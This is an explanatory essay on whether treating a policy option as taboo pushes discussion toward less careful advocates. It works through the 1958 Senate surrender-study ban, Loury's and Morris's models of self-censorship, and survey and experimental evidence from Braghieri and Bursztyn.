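# Does treating a policy option as beyond debate shift the discussion toward less careful actors?

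## What does it mean to put a policy option beyond debate, and what is said to follow?

In August 1958 the United States Senate voted 88 to 2 to forbid federal spending on any study of how or when the country might surrender to a foreign power. Several senators who saw no need for the measure voted for it anyway. Colleagues had warned that a vote against it would look like a willingness to surrender, according to *The Better Dead Than Red Amendment* (American Diplomacy, 2004).

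A policy option is beyond debate, or taboo, when discussing it discredits the speaker, whatever they say about it. The people who can make an option taboo are the mainstream, meaning the parties, officials, experts, companies and news outlets with the most influence over what counts as a serious proposal in a given debate. According to a familiar argument, making an option taboo backfires because careful people drop the subject to protect their reputations, while people with less to lose keep discussing it. Those people then shape what the public hears about the option and perhaps what a government eventually does. Versions of this argument have been made about solar geoengineering (deliberately reflecting some sunlight back to space to cool the planet), Covid lockdowns and, more recently, proposals to pause the development of AI.

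### Rejected, infeasible, ignored or taboo

An option can be missing from public argument for four reasons, only the last of which is a taboo. People may have heard the case for it and found it weak, which leaves its advocates free to come back with better evidence. They may judge the option infeasible. Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, in *Political Feasibility*, call a state of affairs feasible, roughly, if it is one "we could actually bring about", and advocates can dispute that an option is infeasible by pointing to votes, money or engineering. People may ignore the option because nobody with influence has taken it up. Or they may hold it against anyone who raises the option.

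These cases can be told apart by the response a well-informed person gets when she raises the option in public and lists the doubts along with the advantages. If the option has lost on its merits, she hears a rebuttal. If it is infeasible, someone tells her it lacks the votes, and if people are ignoring it, nobody answers. If it is taboo, people question her character, her loyalties, and whether she should keep her job. Senator Styles Bridges responded this way in 1958, when he urged the government to dismiss any employee who took part in a surrender study and described such work as a Communist technique for softening the country up. The economist Loury (1994) similarly distinguishes disagreement over a policy from the quarrel over who may say what about it.

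People do use the label "taboo" too freely, because it flatters them. The psychologist Steven Pinker once published a list of 22 taboo questions, on topics from legal heroin to a market in transplant organs. He called them dangerous ideas, meaning ideas that people denounce because they seem to corrode the moral order, rather than because they are plainly false or harmful. The statistician Gelman, in *What is a taboo question?*, objected that the list was a jumble. He thought some items were so obviously true that nobody could be forbidding them, others were too vague to answer or were value judgements, and several were fair questions with one-sided wording. Pinker answered that he had only collected questions that had met with moralistic or illiberal responses. The response to the person who asks is a better test of a taboo than the topic, which shows very little on its own.

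### Hallin's spheres and the Overton window

Two diagrams appear in almost every discussion of this subject. The media scholar Daniel Hallin drew the older one in *The Uncensored War*, his 1986 book on American coverage of Vietnam, and the press critic Jay Rosen explained it to a wider public in PressThink's *Audience Atomization Overcome* (2009). It is a small circle inside a larger one. The inner circle is the sphere of consensus, which holds whatever journalists think everyone agrees on, so they feel no duty to present opposing views. The ring around it is the sphere of legitimate controversy, which includes elections and legislative debates, and here journalists prize balance. Everything outside the larger circle is the sphere of deviance, which holds the people and views that journalists and the political mainstream "reject as unworthy of being heard".

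A taboo option sits in that outer region, though not necessarily everywhere or permanently. According to MediaSmarts' *The Hidden News*, the death penalty belongs mostly to the sphere of deviance in Canada and to legitimate controversy in the United States, while marriage equality moved from deviance to consensus in Canadian news within a few decades. Rosen adds that such moves usually go unannounced, and that journalists, candidates, parties and shifts in public opinion all cause them. Hallin's scheme describes where a view sits and how reporters treat it there, but it doesn't explain which advocates give up once their view enters the sphere of deviance, or how good the remaining ones are.

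The other diagram comes from Joseph Overton of the Mackinac Center, a free-market think tank in Michigan. According to the Mackinac Center's *What Is the Overton Window* (2025), he wanted to show potential donors in the mid-1990s how a think tank could affect policy without contesting elections or voting on bills. He ranked the possible policies on a topic from less free to more free. His colleague Lehman explains in *The Overton Window* (2010) that the window covers the neighbouring policies that officeholders believe they can support and still be re-elected. Lehman thinks politicians rarely move the window themselves and mostly react to changes that begin in society. Think tanks try to start such changes by getting people to consider unfamiliar ideas.

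So the window measures electoral risk, which is different from disgrace. Lehman's own example is the American health care bill of 2009 and 2010, which lawmakers hesitated to back because voters seemed to dislike it. Yet Congress debated the bill at length, and nobody was disgraced for discussing it. On Lehman's reading, it was outside the window, but it was well within legitimate controversy. Rosen's essay gives an opposite case from the blogger Atrios, who said that Washington journalists in the late 1990s dismissed as crazy the people who thought President Clinton should neither resign nor face impeachment, although most Americans agreed with them. A politician could have held that view at little risk from voters and still have looked like a crank to the press. The backfire argument mainly concerns options like that one, which are disreputable within the mainstream but popular outside it,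 and neither diagram predicts what happens to them.

### What "less careful" means

A careful advocate, in the sense used here, states how uncertain the case is, spells out drawbacks and safeguards, answers criticism, and uses only lawful and honest means. A less careful advocate does these things less often or less well. The definition relies on observable habits because "careful" can easily become a compliment for people one agrees with. It doesn't depend on an advocate's rank, how radical they are, or whether they are right.

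An outsider can be careful. Candace Lightner held no office when she founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving in 1980, after her daughter's death. She lobbied by ordinary, lawful means for a higher drinking age and lower blood alcohol limits, which were specific measures that opponents could examine.

The 1958 Senate shows how careless insiders can be. Senator Richard Russell wrote his amendment in response to newspaper reports of a surrender study. Senator William Knowland told the chamber that no such government study existed, and Senator Richard Neuberger asked whether a news story about painting the White House green would also call for a law, without a hearing to check the story. Knowland's assurance may have oversimplified the matter. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More About Strategic Surrender* lists three studies behind the reports, and explains that many people mistook one of them,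 the book *Strategic Surrender* by Paul Kecskemeti of the RAND Corporation, for a study of survival and surrender by another, unnamed agency. Either way, the senators legislated before finding out whether the reports were true. Rosen makes a comparable charge against political journalists who treated the case for invading Iraq as settled consensus and its opponents as deviants, though one newspaper columnist, Daniel Weintraub, told him that this account of the press was also a flawed piece of conventional wisdom.

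### Four links, any of which can fail

The backfire argument is a chain:

1. Penalty: people who discuss the option pay for it in reputation, work or access.
2. Unequal withdrawal: careful people fall silent at a higher rate than careless ones.
3. Unmet demand: part of the public still wants the option, and other people step forward to offer it.
4. Inheritance: the public later judges the option, or a government enacts it, in the form those other people gave it.

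The whole chain can be doubtful even when each link sounds plausible. If each of the four links had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all four would hold about one time in four.

Evidence that people are penalized for raising a taboo option would be dismissals, withdrawn invitations, or experiments in which an audience rates a speaker lower just for mentioning it. Advocates' complaints are weaker evidence, and cases in which people raised the option and met only disagreement are evidence against a penalty. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable*, Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues (2000) asked politically active students to judge different kinds of buying and selling. Trade in things like votes, body parts and adoption rights drew an average outrage of 4.48 on a seven-point scale, against 2.68 for ordinary purchases such as food or a house. The most outraged students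 also tended to want to punish people who failed to punish offenders, though the correlation was modest, at around 0.3. If this holds more widely, an editor or conference host who gives a taboo option a hearing also risks punishment. Libertarian students showed little outrage, so the size of a penalty depends on whose approval the speaker needs.

Unequal withdrawal is a selection effect, in which the mix of people who speak changes because a penalty affects some more heavily than others. To establish it, a researcher would score advocates on the four marks before and after the penalty appeared, and find that careful advocates had left at a higher rate than careless ones. The claim would fail if both groups left at the same rate, or if careless advocates left first, which could easily happen where careful ones have secure jobs and can phrase things tactfully.

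Another experiment by Tetlock and his co-authors suggests why being careful might count against someone. They gave 228 people a story about a hospital director who could spend a million dollars on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. In some versions he decided quickly and easily, and in others only after long and difficult thought. The director who thought hard drew more outrage than the one who decided quickly (4.48 against 3.23), even when he chose to save the boy. But when he had to choose which of two sick children would get a single liver, readers thought better of him if he had agonised over the decision. Careful people weigh costs, and doing so made the director look worse when the choice was between money and a life. However, participants only judged an administrator's decision and didn't have to choose between speaking up and keeping quiet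 themselves, so the study makes it plausible that such judgments keep careful people quiet but doesn't test this.

Evidence of unmet demand would be polls in which support for the option holds steady while the mainstream shuns it, together with new people or organisations, including companies, that gain a following by taking it up. If support fades once respectable voices stop mentioning the option, that would be evidence against unmet demand. Rosen's essay gives a reason to think that this link is stronger than it used to be. Newspaper and television audiences were connected to the outlet but not to each other, so people who disagreed with the outlet's boundaries had nowhere to go. Online they find one another easily, and bloggers build a following by serving them. Hallin, replying to the essay, doubted that opinion on the internet is any closer to what the public thinks. His caution applies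 here because an option can have many vocal advocates without having wide public support.

Inheritance takes the longest to observe. Supporting evidence would be a law or ballot proposal whose wording can be traced to the careless advocates' drafts, or polls in which people turn against an option when they learn who champions it. The link fails if officials discard those drafts and write their own when the option comes back, however unpleasant the debate was in the meantime.

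### What else might happen

The simplest alternative to a shift toward less careful actors is that the option fades from discussion, which anyone who thinks the taboo wise will regard as success. This seems to have happened to surrender planning. American Diplomacy treats Russell's law as having no practical consequences and mentions no reckless advocate of surrender. The ban remains in force as section 3328 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code.

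Careful work may also continue in private or in places the penalty does not reach. Russell's law cut off federal money but left scholars otherwise free, and within about a year an academic journal published a review essay, *Strategic Surrender* (1959), on the Senate debate and Kecskemeti's book. Where such work continues, a government that later changes its mind has sound analysis to use.

A taboo can also leave a government unprepared if it later needs the option. During the 1958 debate, Senator John Sherman Cooper wondered whether the amendment would cover a situation like the fall of Corregidor, the island fortress in the Philippines that American forces surrendered to Japan in 1942. A government that has never allowed anyone to study surrender terms will improvise when it needs them in a hurry. This is a real harm, but it doesn't support the backfire argument, because it comes from a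 lack of plans and involves no careless advocates.

### A larger share or a larger number

"The discussion shifts toward careless people" can mean that their share of the speakers rises or that their number does. If *C* careful and *L* careless people discuss an option, and a fraction *p* of the careful and *q* of the careless go on talking after a penalty, the careless share moves from *L*/(*L* + *C*) to *qL*/(*qL* + *pC*). It rises whenever *q* is larger than *p*, even if most of the careless people stop talking. For example, if there are 80 careful and 20 careless speakers, and a quarter of the careful and half of the careless remain, 20 careful and 10 careless speakers are left. The careless share rises from 20 to 33 per cent, although the number of careless speakers halves.

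If careful people withdraw at a higher rate than careless ones, the careless share can therefore rise, but the number of careless people cannot. That number grows only if newcomers join, drawn by unmet demand or perhaps by the attraction of the forbidden. Gelman remarks that calling an idea a heresy has become a kind of compliment. The number matters if the worry is that careless people will persuade or frighten the public, though the size of their audience is a better measure, since one broadcaster can reach more people than a hundred pamphleteers. The share matters if the worry is that a minister looking for a workable draft will find only bad ones.

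### Which came first

Finding careless people among those who discuss a taboo option proves little about the taboo's effect, since they may be the reason the option became taboo. Participants in *What truths are actually taboo*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, describe how this can happen. Listeners notice that a statement tends to come from people with false beliefs and nasty sentiments, and begin to treat it as a sign of those sentiments. One participant calls the result a self-fulfilling prophecy, presumably because decent people then avoid the statement, which strengthens the correlation. On this account, carelessness produces the taboo, which then produces more carelessness, and observing the debate at a single point in time cannot show how much each contributed.

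Cold fusion, the claim that nuclear fusion can occur at around room temperature, raises the same difficulty, although it is a research topic rather than a policy. In *Risk and Scientific Reputation*, the philosopher of science Price (2022) recalls its public and controversial debut in 1989 and describes it as a real-world example of maverick science. If the first announcements were hasty, the carelessness came before the bad reputation. Someone who surveyed the field thirty years later and found mostly mavericks could not tell from that whether shunning had driven careful researchers out or few had ever worked in it.

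Comparing advocates before and after the penalty helps test the backfire argument. If they scored just as badly on the four marks before it as after, the taboo did not make them careless. If particular careful people argued for the option, stopped when the penalty arrived and said privately that this was why, the argument becomes much stronger. Comparing countries helps less, because the causation could run the other way. Canadian supporters of the death penalty might turn out to be less careful than American ones, but Canadians might have put the subject out of bounds because of how its supporters argued. A better test comes when a taboo lifts, as it did for marriage equality. If the penalty for advocacy had been keeping careful people away, they should return once it eases, and the average quality of the advocates should rise.

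## Why would a penalty on speaking silence careful people first?

The second link in the backfire argument, unequal withdrawal, requires some people to have more reason than others to keep quiet. In *Self-Censorship in Public Discourse*, Loury explains how this can happen, starting with the audience. A man listening to a political speaker can't see her motives, and she may be steering him toward something he wouldn't want. So he searches her words for clues and asks, "What type of person would say such a thing?" Loury thinks this habit is a sensible defence, though high-minded people disapprove of it. A speaker who shares our goals will at worst manipulate us toward ends we would have chosen anyway, so it makes sense to find out whether she shares them before trusting her facts.

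### How the silence sustains itself

The argument has two premises. The people most faithful to a community's values are, by and large, also the people who most want to stay in good standing with its other members, and everyone knows that the community withdraws good standing from anyone who speaks offensively. People who care about belonging therefore have a strong reason to avoid offensive remarks, and those who make them will mostly be people who care little about it. So a listener who hears such a remark and knows nothing else about the speaker should, even if he has no prejudice, think it more likely than before that she doesn't share the community's values.

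Faithful members who have doubts can foresee this inference, and the prudent ones say nothing. Almost everyone who still makes the remark is then unfaithful, which makes listeners' suspicion more accurate and gives the next doubter more reason to keep quiet. This pattern needs no censor to sustain it. Economists call it an equilibrium because nobody can do better by changing course while everyone else carries on as before.

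Protesting one's sincerity doesn't help. People once said "some of my best friends are..." and meant it, but according to Loury, listeners now take the phrase as a sign that a bigoted remark is coming. Complaining about the restriction doesn't help either, since the people who gain most from lifting it are the ones listeners already distrust. Outsiders get more latitude because a visitor who uses a forbidden phrase may not have known how it would sound, so listeners learn little about him from it.

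Loury compares this to Gresham's law, the rule in economics that bad money drives out good. When two currencies circulate and one is intrinsically worth more, people hoard the better money and spend the worse, until only the worse changes hands. Moderates likewise keep their opinions to themselves for fear that listeners will mistake them for zealots. So public argument over abortion, his tentative example, may be more polarised than people's actual views.

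Loury's fullest illustration comes from American campuses in the mid-to-late 1980s, when activists wanted universities to sell their shares in companies doing business in South Africa. Supporting the sale had come to mean opposing apartheid, and the South African government was the most visible proponent of the argument that sanctions would hurt black South Africans. Loury imagines a liberal university president who thinks that selling is a mistake and that educational exchanges would do more good. If he says so, his students will take him for an obstructionist, and because he is committed to fighting racism, he minds this more than most administrators would. Presidents like him therefore gave in early. Those who kept resisting increasingly had little record of supporting progressive causes, so resistance became a reliable sign of indifference to the cause, and any liberal who still hesitated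 had more to fear. Even proposing to study the effects of sanctions before deciding was politically dangerous.

Loury presents this as a reconstruction. He does not list the presidents' private opinions or the dates on which they gave way, and he names three men with solid liberal reputations, David Riesman, Clark Kerr and Alan Pifer, who opposed divestment openly. The example also does not cover the full backfire argument. Loury complains that universities decided without a proper debate, but he describes no careless champion who took over the case against divestment and later put it into practice.

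### The effect in numbers

To illustrate how large the effect could be, suppose 1,000 people think an option deserves a hearing, 900 of them careful and 100 careless. Each person places a value on speaking up, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, and speaks if that value exceeds the penalty.

| Penalty on the careful | Penalty on the careless | Careful speakers | Careless speakers | Careless share |
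|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 9 | 2 | 90 | 80 | 47% |
| 9.8 | 2 | 18 | 80 | 82% |
| 9 | 9 | 90 | 10 | 10% |

With no penalty, everyone speaks, and one speaker in ten is careless. When the penalty is 9 for careful people and 2 for careless people, nearly half the speakers are careless. Listeners notice and grow more suspicious of anybody who raises the subject. If that suspicion raises the penalty for careful people to 9.8, four-fifths of the remaining careful speakers drop out, and the careless share reaches 82 per cent. If the penalty kept rising with the careless share at the same rate, the next increase would take it past 10, and no careful person would speak.

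In the last row, both groups lose 9, and the careless share is back at 10 per cent, although only 100 people are still talking.

In the third row, the taboo has driven away 882 careful people but only 20 careless ones, so the careless share has risen even though the number of careless speakers has fallen from 100 to 80.

### Advisers who want to be heard again

Loury argued without a mathematical model and assumed that people want good standing. The economist Stephen Morris asked whether an expert who cared only about good policy would want it too. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) imagines a social scientist advising a policy maker on affirmative action. She isn't racist, but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. A racist adviser would also oppose it, so her honest recommendation would make her look racist, and the policy maker would then discount her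 advice on other questions. To protect her influence over those later decisions, she may recommend affirmative action after all. But the policy maker can work out that she has this motive, so he wouldn't believe the recommendation even if she meant it.

The formal model has two rounds. In each, the truth is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the adviser receives a hint that is correct with probability γ, which is between a half and one. She reports 0 or 1 to the decision maker, who then picks a number. His best choice is the probability he now assigns to 1. He doesn't know whether she is a good adviser, who wants exactly what he wants, or a biased one, who always wants the number to be as high as possible. After he chooses, he learns the truth and revises his opinion of her before the second round.

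In the second round, advisers no longer have a reputation to protect, so the good adviser reports her hint and the biased one says 1 whatever her hint. The less the decision maker trusts an adviser, the more he discounts a report of 1. Suppose hints are right three times in four. If he thinks she is equally likely to be good or biased, a report of 1 raises his estimate of the probability that 1 is correct from 50 to 58 per cent, compared with 75 per cent if he is certain she is good. A good adviser therefore wants to enter the second round with a good reputation, because the decision maker will then make better use of what she tells him.

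In the first round, suppose a good adviser reports honestly, a biased one always says 1, and the decision-maker again starts from even odds. If she reports 0, he concludes that she is good, since a biased adviser would never say it. If she reports 1, the chance that she is good falls to 20 per cent if she turns out to be wrong, and to 43 per cent even if she turns out to be right. In general, if he initially puts the chance that she is good at λ, a correct report of 1 changes it to λγ/(λγ + 1 − λ), which is lower whenever γ is less than one. Morris proves that in every equilibrium where reports carry any information, reporting 1 lowers the adviser's reputation and reporting 0 raises it, whatever the truth proves to be.

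She is therefore tempted to report 0 when her hint is 1. The temptation grows as good advisers say 0 more often, because a report of 1 then points more strongly to a biased adviser. A false 0 also does less harm, because the decision maker learns very little from a report that nearly everyone makes. If she cares enough about the second round, the only equilibrium left in the first is one in which he learns nothing from her, which leaves both worse off because they wanted the same decision.

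However, with the figures used above, and a biased adviser who cares equally about both rounds, the good adviser still does best by being honest unless the second decision matters to her about twelve times as much as the first. Morris notes that reputation has its effect when the current decision is relatively unimportant. But his results for the first round hold whatever the adviser's reason for wanting a good reputation. An adviser who fears for her job has more at stake than her future influence, so she might shade her advice on important decisions too.

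The model only partly supports the backfire argument. The adviser has to report something, so she misleads instead of falling silent. When her fear is greatest, the biased adviser gains nothing from it, because nobody believes a report of 1 any more. The decision maker is left ignorant, but the biased adviser hasn't swayed him. In milder cases, suspicion also does the decision maker some good, because it leads biased advisers to moderate what they say and helps him identify them. Morris concludes that these gains may or may not outweigh the lost information.

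He also describes cases in which the problem goes away. Fear for her reputation can keep an adviser honest if she can prove afterwards what her hint was, or if hints are never wrong. She can also stay honest if biased advisers are equally common on both sides, at least when there are only two possible reports, because then neither report makes her look biased. That last condition will seldom hold for a taboo, which is usually one-sided.

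### Do careful people have more to lose?

Neither model represents carelessness as measured by the four marks. The people who keep talking in Loury's model are weakly attached to the community, and the people to fear in Morris's are biased. A retired scholar in another country may be scrupulous about evidence while being indifferent to the community's good opinion. A devoted party member may be sloppy with facts, and will fall silent along with the other loyal members.

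Suppose the thousand people are also divided into those attached to the community, who lose 9 by speaking, and those detached from it, who lose 2. If half of the careful people and half of the careless ones are attached, 405 careful and 45 careless people speak. Detached people rise from half of the speakers to 89 per cent, as Loury would expect, but the careless share stays at 10 per cent. Now suppose that nine in ten careful people are attached but only one in ten careless people are. Then 153 careful and 73 careless people speak, and the careless share rises to 32 per cent. The backfire argument therefore also needs the premise that careful people tend to have more to lose.

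A penalty on speaking may silence careful people first because many of them hold posts that they earned by being careful and that an employer can take away. They also often expect to give advice again, like the social scientist who worries about her next recommendation. Careful speech may also be easier to use against the speaker. Writing about the anti-communist investigations of the 1940s and 1950s, Loury observes that nuanced arguments and fine distinctions become too risky when opponents are ready to distort whatever is said. A loyal anti-communist who disliked the investigators' methods was wise to say nothing. However, Senator Joseph McCarthy, the careless man who benefited from that silence, was enforcing the taboo.

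But the premise could be false in a given debate. Careful people tend to rely on evidence that others can check, and Morris thinks reputation can keep an adviser honest when she can prove what she knew.

Loury (2025), in *Self-Censorship*, reprinted the 1994 essay with a new afterword on speaking in wartime, and he returned to the theory in a lecture at Stanford in February 2026. Loury (2026), in *Self-Censorship, Social Information, and the Conditions of Public Reason*, describes the process as adverse selection, the problem an insurer faces when rising premiums drive away healthy customers and leave it with the sick ones. He says that those who keep speaking are either insulated from the penalty or reject their audience's moral premises, while "the cautious, empirically minded middle withdraws". He assumes here that people who are cautious about their reputations are also the most attentive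 to evidence, but he gives no separate argument for this. They needn't be, and a speaker insulated from the penalty may be very careful.

The lecture does suggest another reason careful people might withdraw first. Loury has the speaker weigh the penalty against her chance of persuading anyone, which shrinks as the audience becomes more polarised. Suppose that everyone in the thousand loses only 2 by speaking. Suppose also that careful people speak to persuade, and a polarised audience cuts the value of doing so to a quarter of what it was, while careless people enjoy the attention as much as ever. Then 180 careful and 80 careless people speak, and the careless share is 31 per cent, although the penalty is the same for everyone. Experiments and surveys would be needed to show whether people's motives divide this way.

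### Tenure, courage and anonymity

The premise is weakest where careful people have protection. A professor with tenure is hard to dismiss, and may be able to raise an option that would end a junior civil servant's career. Tenure is only partial protection, since Loury points out that academic careers also depend on colleagues' opinions and on funding. Other people have what he called "natural cover" in 1994, which means listeners don't immediately suspect their motives. His example is Richard Nixon, whose record as a staunch anti-communist allowed him to change American policy toward China after two decades in which others hardly dared to discuss it. Such cover has no particular connection with care, so it could protect careful and careless speakers alike.

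Some people speak despite the penalty. If 100 of the 900 careful people refused to be intimidated, a penalty of 9.8 would leave 116 careful speakers and 80 careless ones, and the careless share would be 41 per cent instead of 82. Loury ended his 1994 essay by hoping for such people, and borrowed from the Czech dissident Václav Havel the idea of resolving to "live within the truth" whatever the consequences. He has since tried this himself. According to Kirkus Reviews (2025), he hinted at his doubts about Israel's conduct in Gaza while speaking at a Florida synagogue, and was angrily denounced. In the 2026 lecture he no longer thinks institutions can rely on courage alone. The Stanford Daily's *‘Disagreement itself has become morally legible’* (2026) reported that when someone in the audience asked about a solution, he admitted to being pessimistic.

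One of Loury's cases shows why courage may not be enough. Philipp Jenninger, the president of the West German parliament, gave a speech in November 1988 on the fiftieth anniversary of Kristallnacht, the night of attacks on Jews across Germany. He described, as though thinking aloud, why ordinary Germans of the 1930s had admired Hitler. Jenninger was a lifelong opponent of Nazism, and nobody accused him of antisemitism. Virtually all reviewers of the speech found nothing untrue or malicious in it, but he still had to resign. Loury concedes that this doesn't quite fit his theory, in which listeners punish a speaker because they are unsure of her values. He suggests that some people knew Jenninger was no sympathiser but thought that tolerating the speech would embolden real neo-Nazis. If audiences reason like that, a careful speaker with an excellent record can lose as much as someone whose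 values are in doubt.

Anonymity instead stops listeners from connecting the remark with a person. In the example, it would reduce the penalty to zero and restore all 1,000 speakers, one in ten of them careless. Loury includes it among his remedies. He also proposes permanent research units that would study the causes of racial disparities, recommend no policies, and publish under the institution's name so that no individual had to answer for a finding. But readers can't use an anonymous author's record to judge how careful she is, and a careless author loses one of his few reasons for restraint.

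### Refuges for banned opinion

People who lose their place in one forum sometimes open another, where the same kind of selection can happen. Scott Alexander's *Neutral vs Conservative* (2017) describes how Reddit, a discussion site, banned various users and restricted offensive topics. Some of the people this angered set up a copy called Voat, which promised to welcome everyone whatever their opinions. Practically all of Reddit's offensive users moved there, but only a small percentage of ordinary users did, out of curiosity or principle. Alexander concluded that anyone who founds a community to escape witch-hunts will get "approximately three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches", even if the witch-hunts really were wrong.

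The numbers are a joke, but the arithmetic behind them is sound. If 1 per cent of a site's 10,000 ordinary users and all 300 of its offensive users move to a new site, offensive users go from 3 per cent of the old site to 75 per cent of the new one. Voat's rules resembled Reddit's before the crackdown, which is some reason to attribute the difference between the sites to who joined Voat. The evidence is slight, though, because Alexander reports only his impressions of Voat and a look at its top three stories.

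In Alexander's version, unlike Loury's, the careful people needn't have been afraid. Most of the careful people on Reddit had no reason to leave, and the refuge filled up with people who did. Alexander thinks American conservatives went through something similar when they left universities and newspapers that leaned left and built their own institutions. The departures tilted the old institutions further left, the worst of the new ones made liberals feel justified in their own bias, and more conservatives left. He is a liberal and warns readers to allow for that when he calls the conservative outlets worse. One reader objected that those outlets had been right to doubt reports of a wave of hate crimes after the 2016 election. Alexander replied that anyone can find one side correct by picking the issues on which it was correct. There is better evidence on whether excluded political parties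 fill up in the same way.

Refuges can also develop taboos of their own. The University of Austin launched in 2021 to encourage fearless inquiry. According to a Politico article that Loury discusses in the lecture, several prominent advisers have since left, complaining that it was drifting toward an ideological agenda. Loury sits on one of the university's advisory boards and hopes the concerns are unfounded. But the reports don't surprise him, because a university founded to oppose one orthodoxy attracts an audience with its own expectations, and the university's members soon learn which conclusions that audience will hold against them.

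## Do experiments and surveys show this pattern of silence?

Experiments can show whether people change what they say when others are watching, because a researcher can ask two random groups the same questions and promise anonymity to only one. The economist Braghieri (2024) did this in *Political Correctness, Social Image, and Information Transmission* with 1,699 undergraduates at the University of California's Santa Barbara and San Diego campuses, in three waves between 2019 and 2023. The students rated, from 0 to 10, how much they agreed with a list of statements. Every wave included eight sensitive statements, on subjects such as Confederate statues and reparations for slavery, and five less sensitive ones, on subjects such as import tariffs and school uniforms.

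Braghieri told one group that other students would see only the totals. He told the other group that about 200 students would see their individual answers, and that they didn't need to type in their names because the laboratory's system already had them. In the San Diego wave, the screen then displayed the student's name.

On the sensitive statements, the public group's answers were about 0.13 standard deviations closer to the view that students considered more acceptable on campus. On the dull ones, the two groups hardly differed. The shift on each sensitive statement was small, between 0.11 and 0.33 of a point on the ten-point scale, and none is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level once Braghieri corrects for testing eight statements. In an earlier version of the paper, Braghieri (2021) found a larger average shift of 0.24 standard deviations in the first wave alone.

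### How much the public answers conceal

A small shift in answers can still destroy a lot of information. If every student added one point to every answer, a listener who knew this could subtract the point and lose nothing. But in Braghieri's model, listeners can lose information in two ways. Students with different opinions may give the same approved answer. Students may also differ in how much they care about approval, and then a listener can't tell a sincere 7 from a 5 that an anxious student has raised to 7.

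Braghieri measured the loss of information by checking how well the answers predicted other things about the students, such as their politics. Public statements were 30 to 50 per cent less informative than private ones, according to Orlando's *Political Opinions Under Pressure*, an article from Braghieri's university. Suppose someone picked one Democrat and one other student at random from the San Diego wave and used their answers on the sensitive statements to guess which was the Democrat. The guess would be right 82 per cent of the time with the private answers and 75 per cent with the public ones, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Answers on the dull subjects were almost useless in both groups.

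The experiment tests whether people adjust the opinions they state in front of an audience. It can't test whether they withdraw, because everyone had to answer, as the adviser does in Morris's model. Orlando reports that independents and Republicans shifted more than Democrats did, so public answers made the campuses look more uniform than they were. However, a student's party is no indication of how carefully she argues.

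In a second experiment, Braghieri asked 656 students to guess what their peers had said. Orlando reports that students tended to take public answers as sincere when nothing drew their attention to the social pressure, whereas Loury and Morris assume that listeners allow for the speaker's motives. But the San Diego forecasters overestimated the distortion in public answers to sensitive questions, while an earlier group at Santa Barbara, who had seen two worked examples, did not.

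### Evidence as social cover

Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues (2023), in *Justifying Dissent*, studied the penalty for dissent more directly, focusing mainly on the movement to defund the police. Judging by a survey they cite on cutting police budgets, only a quarter of Democrats privately supported the movement. Yet 80 per cent of the Democrats they questioned expected a strong or significant backlash if they opposed defunding on social media.

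The researchers showed Democrats and independents a newspaper article in which a Princeton criminologist argued that more police on the street means less violent crime. Participants who then joined a campaign against defunding the police saw the article again and decided whether to let the researchers schedule a tweet from their own accounts. One version of the tweet said that the participant had been shown the article before joining the campaign, and the other said "after". Both were true, but only the first let readers think that the evidence had changed the participant's mind.

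Across two rounds with 1,058 participants, 66 per cent agreed to the "before" tweet and 55 per cent to the "after" tweet. The same wording made no clear difference in tweets about saving the Amazon rainforest and abolishing daylight saving time, which carry little stigma. The researchers never posted any of the tweets.

Another group of participants saw one of the tweets and could deny its author a one-dollar bonus. Of those who saw the "after" version, 47 per cent denied the bonus, 7 points more than among those who saw the "before" version. That gap is better evidence of a penalty than the 47 per cent, because some people might deny a stranger a bonus whatever the tweet was about. It supports the first step in the backfire argument, that people are penalised for raising a stigmatised view, though losing a dollar is a much smaller penalty than losing a job.

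Bursztyn and colleagues argue that a good rationale lets moderates speak who would otherwise fear being taken for extremists. If so, careful people may have an advantage that the backfire argument overlooks, because they are the most likely to cite evidence, and citing it reduces the penalty. In a further test with 1,017 people, a highly credible source raised the share who said they would be willing to post from 57 to 67 per cent, while a less credible one raised it by 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

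But a source can provide this cover without arguing carefully, as long as the audience believes it could have persuaded the speaker. The researchers repeated the experiment with conservatives, who could tweet in favour of deporting all illegal immigrants from Mexico. The rationale was a clip of Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson claiming that illegal immigrants commit violent crimes at vastly higher rates than citizens. Willingness to tweet rose from 47 to 64 per cent, a larger increase than the criminologist's article had produced among liberals.

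The mainstream can also remove this cover. If people think only disreputable people read a source, anyone who cites it looks disreputable too. A taboo may also prevent respectable research that would have provided cover, as Russell's ban on federally funded surrender studies could have prevented it.

The experiment could also have missed the most timid people. Of the 1,122 people who entered the first round, 523 remained in the final sample, which included only those who had logged in with their Twitter accounts and joined the campaign. Anyone too nervous to do either would have dropped out before the researchers asked about the tweet.

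### When a stigma lifts

A penalty can also disappear quickly. For *From Extreme to Mainstream* (2020), Bursztyn, Egorov and Fiorin recruited 1,600 people from the Pittsburgh area in 2018 and offered each a dollar to authorise a donation to the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which wants less immigration, both legal and illegal. Participants read that the group's founder thought European-American culture could survive only with a clear European-American majority. The researchers treat agreeing to the donation as a xenophobic act.

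The researchers told half of the participants that Hillary Clinton had won Pittsburgh's county in 2016, and the other half that Donald Trump had won its metropolitan area. Both statements were true. Within each half, they promised some people anonymity and hinted to the rest that a website might show their names beside their decisions. The shares of each group who agreed to the donation were as follows:

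| | Told that Clinton won | Told that Trump won |
|---|---|---|
| Decision private | 30% | 31% |
| Decision public | 20% | 33% |

Among people who had heard that Clinton won, about a third fewer donated when they expected others to see their choice than when it was private, but there was no such drop among people who had heard that Trump won. The two groups donated at almost the same rate in private, so the news about Trump seems to have made people readier to show an opinion they already held. A 2017 version of the paper by Bursztyn and colleagues reported an earlier experiment in which Trump's actual victory also closed the gap between public and private choices.

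These results bear somewhat on the third link, unmet demand. Stigma hid part of the demand for the anti-immigration cause but didn't make people less willing to act on it in private. However, the participants spent only a few minutes thinking about their neighbours' votes, so the experiment can't show whether support would fade after years in which no respectable person defended the cause.

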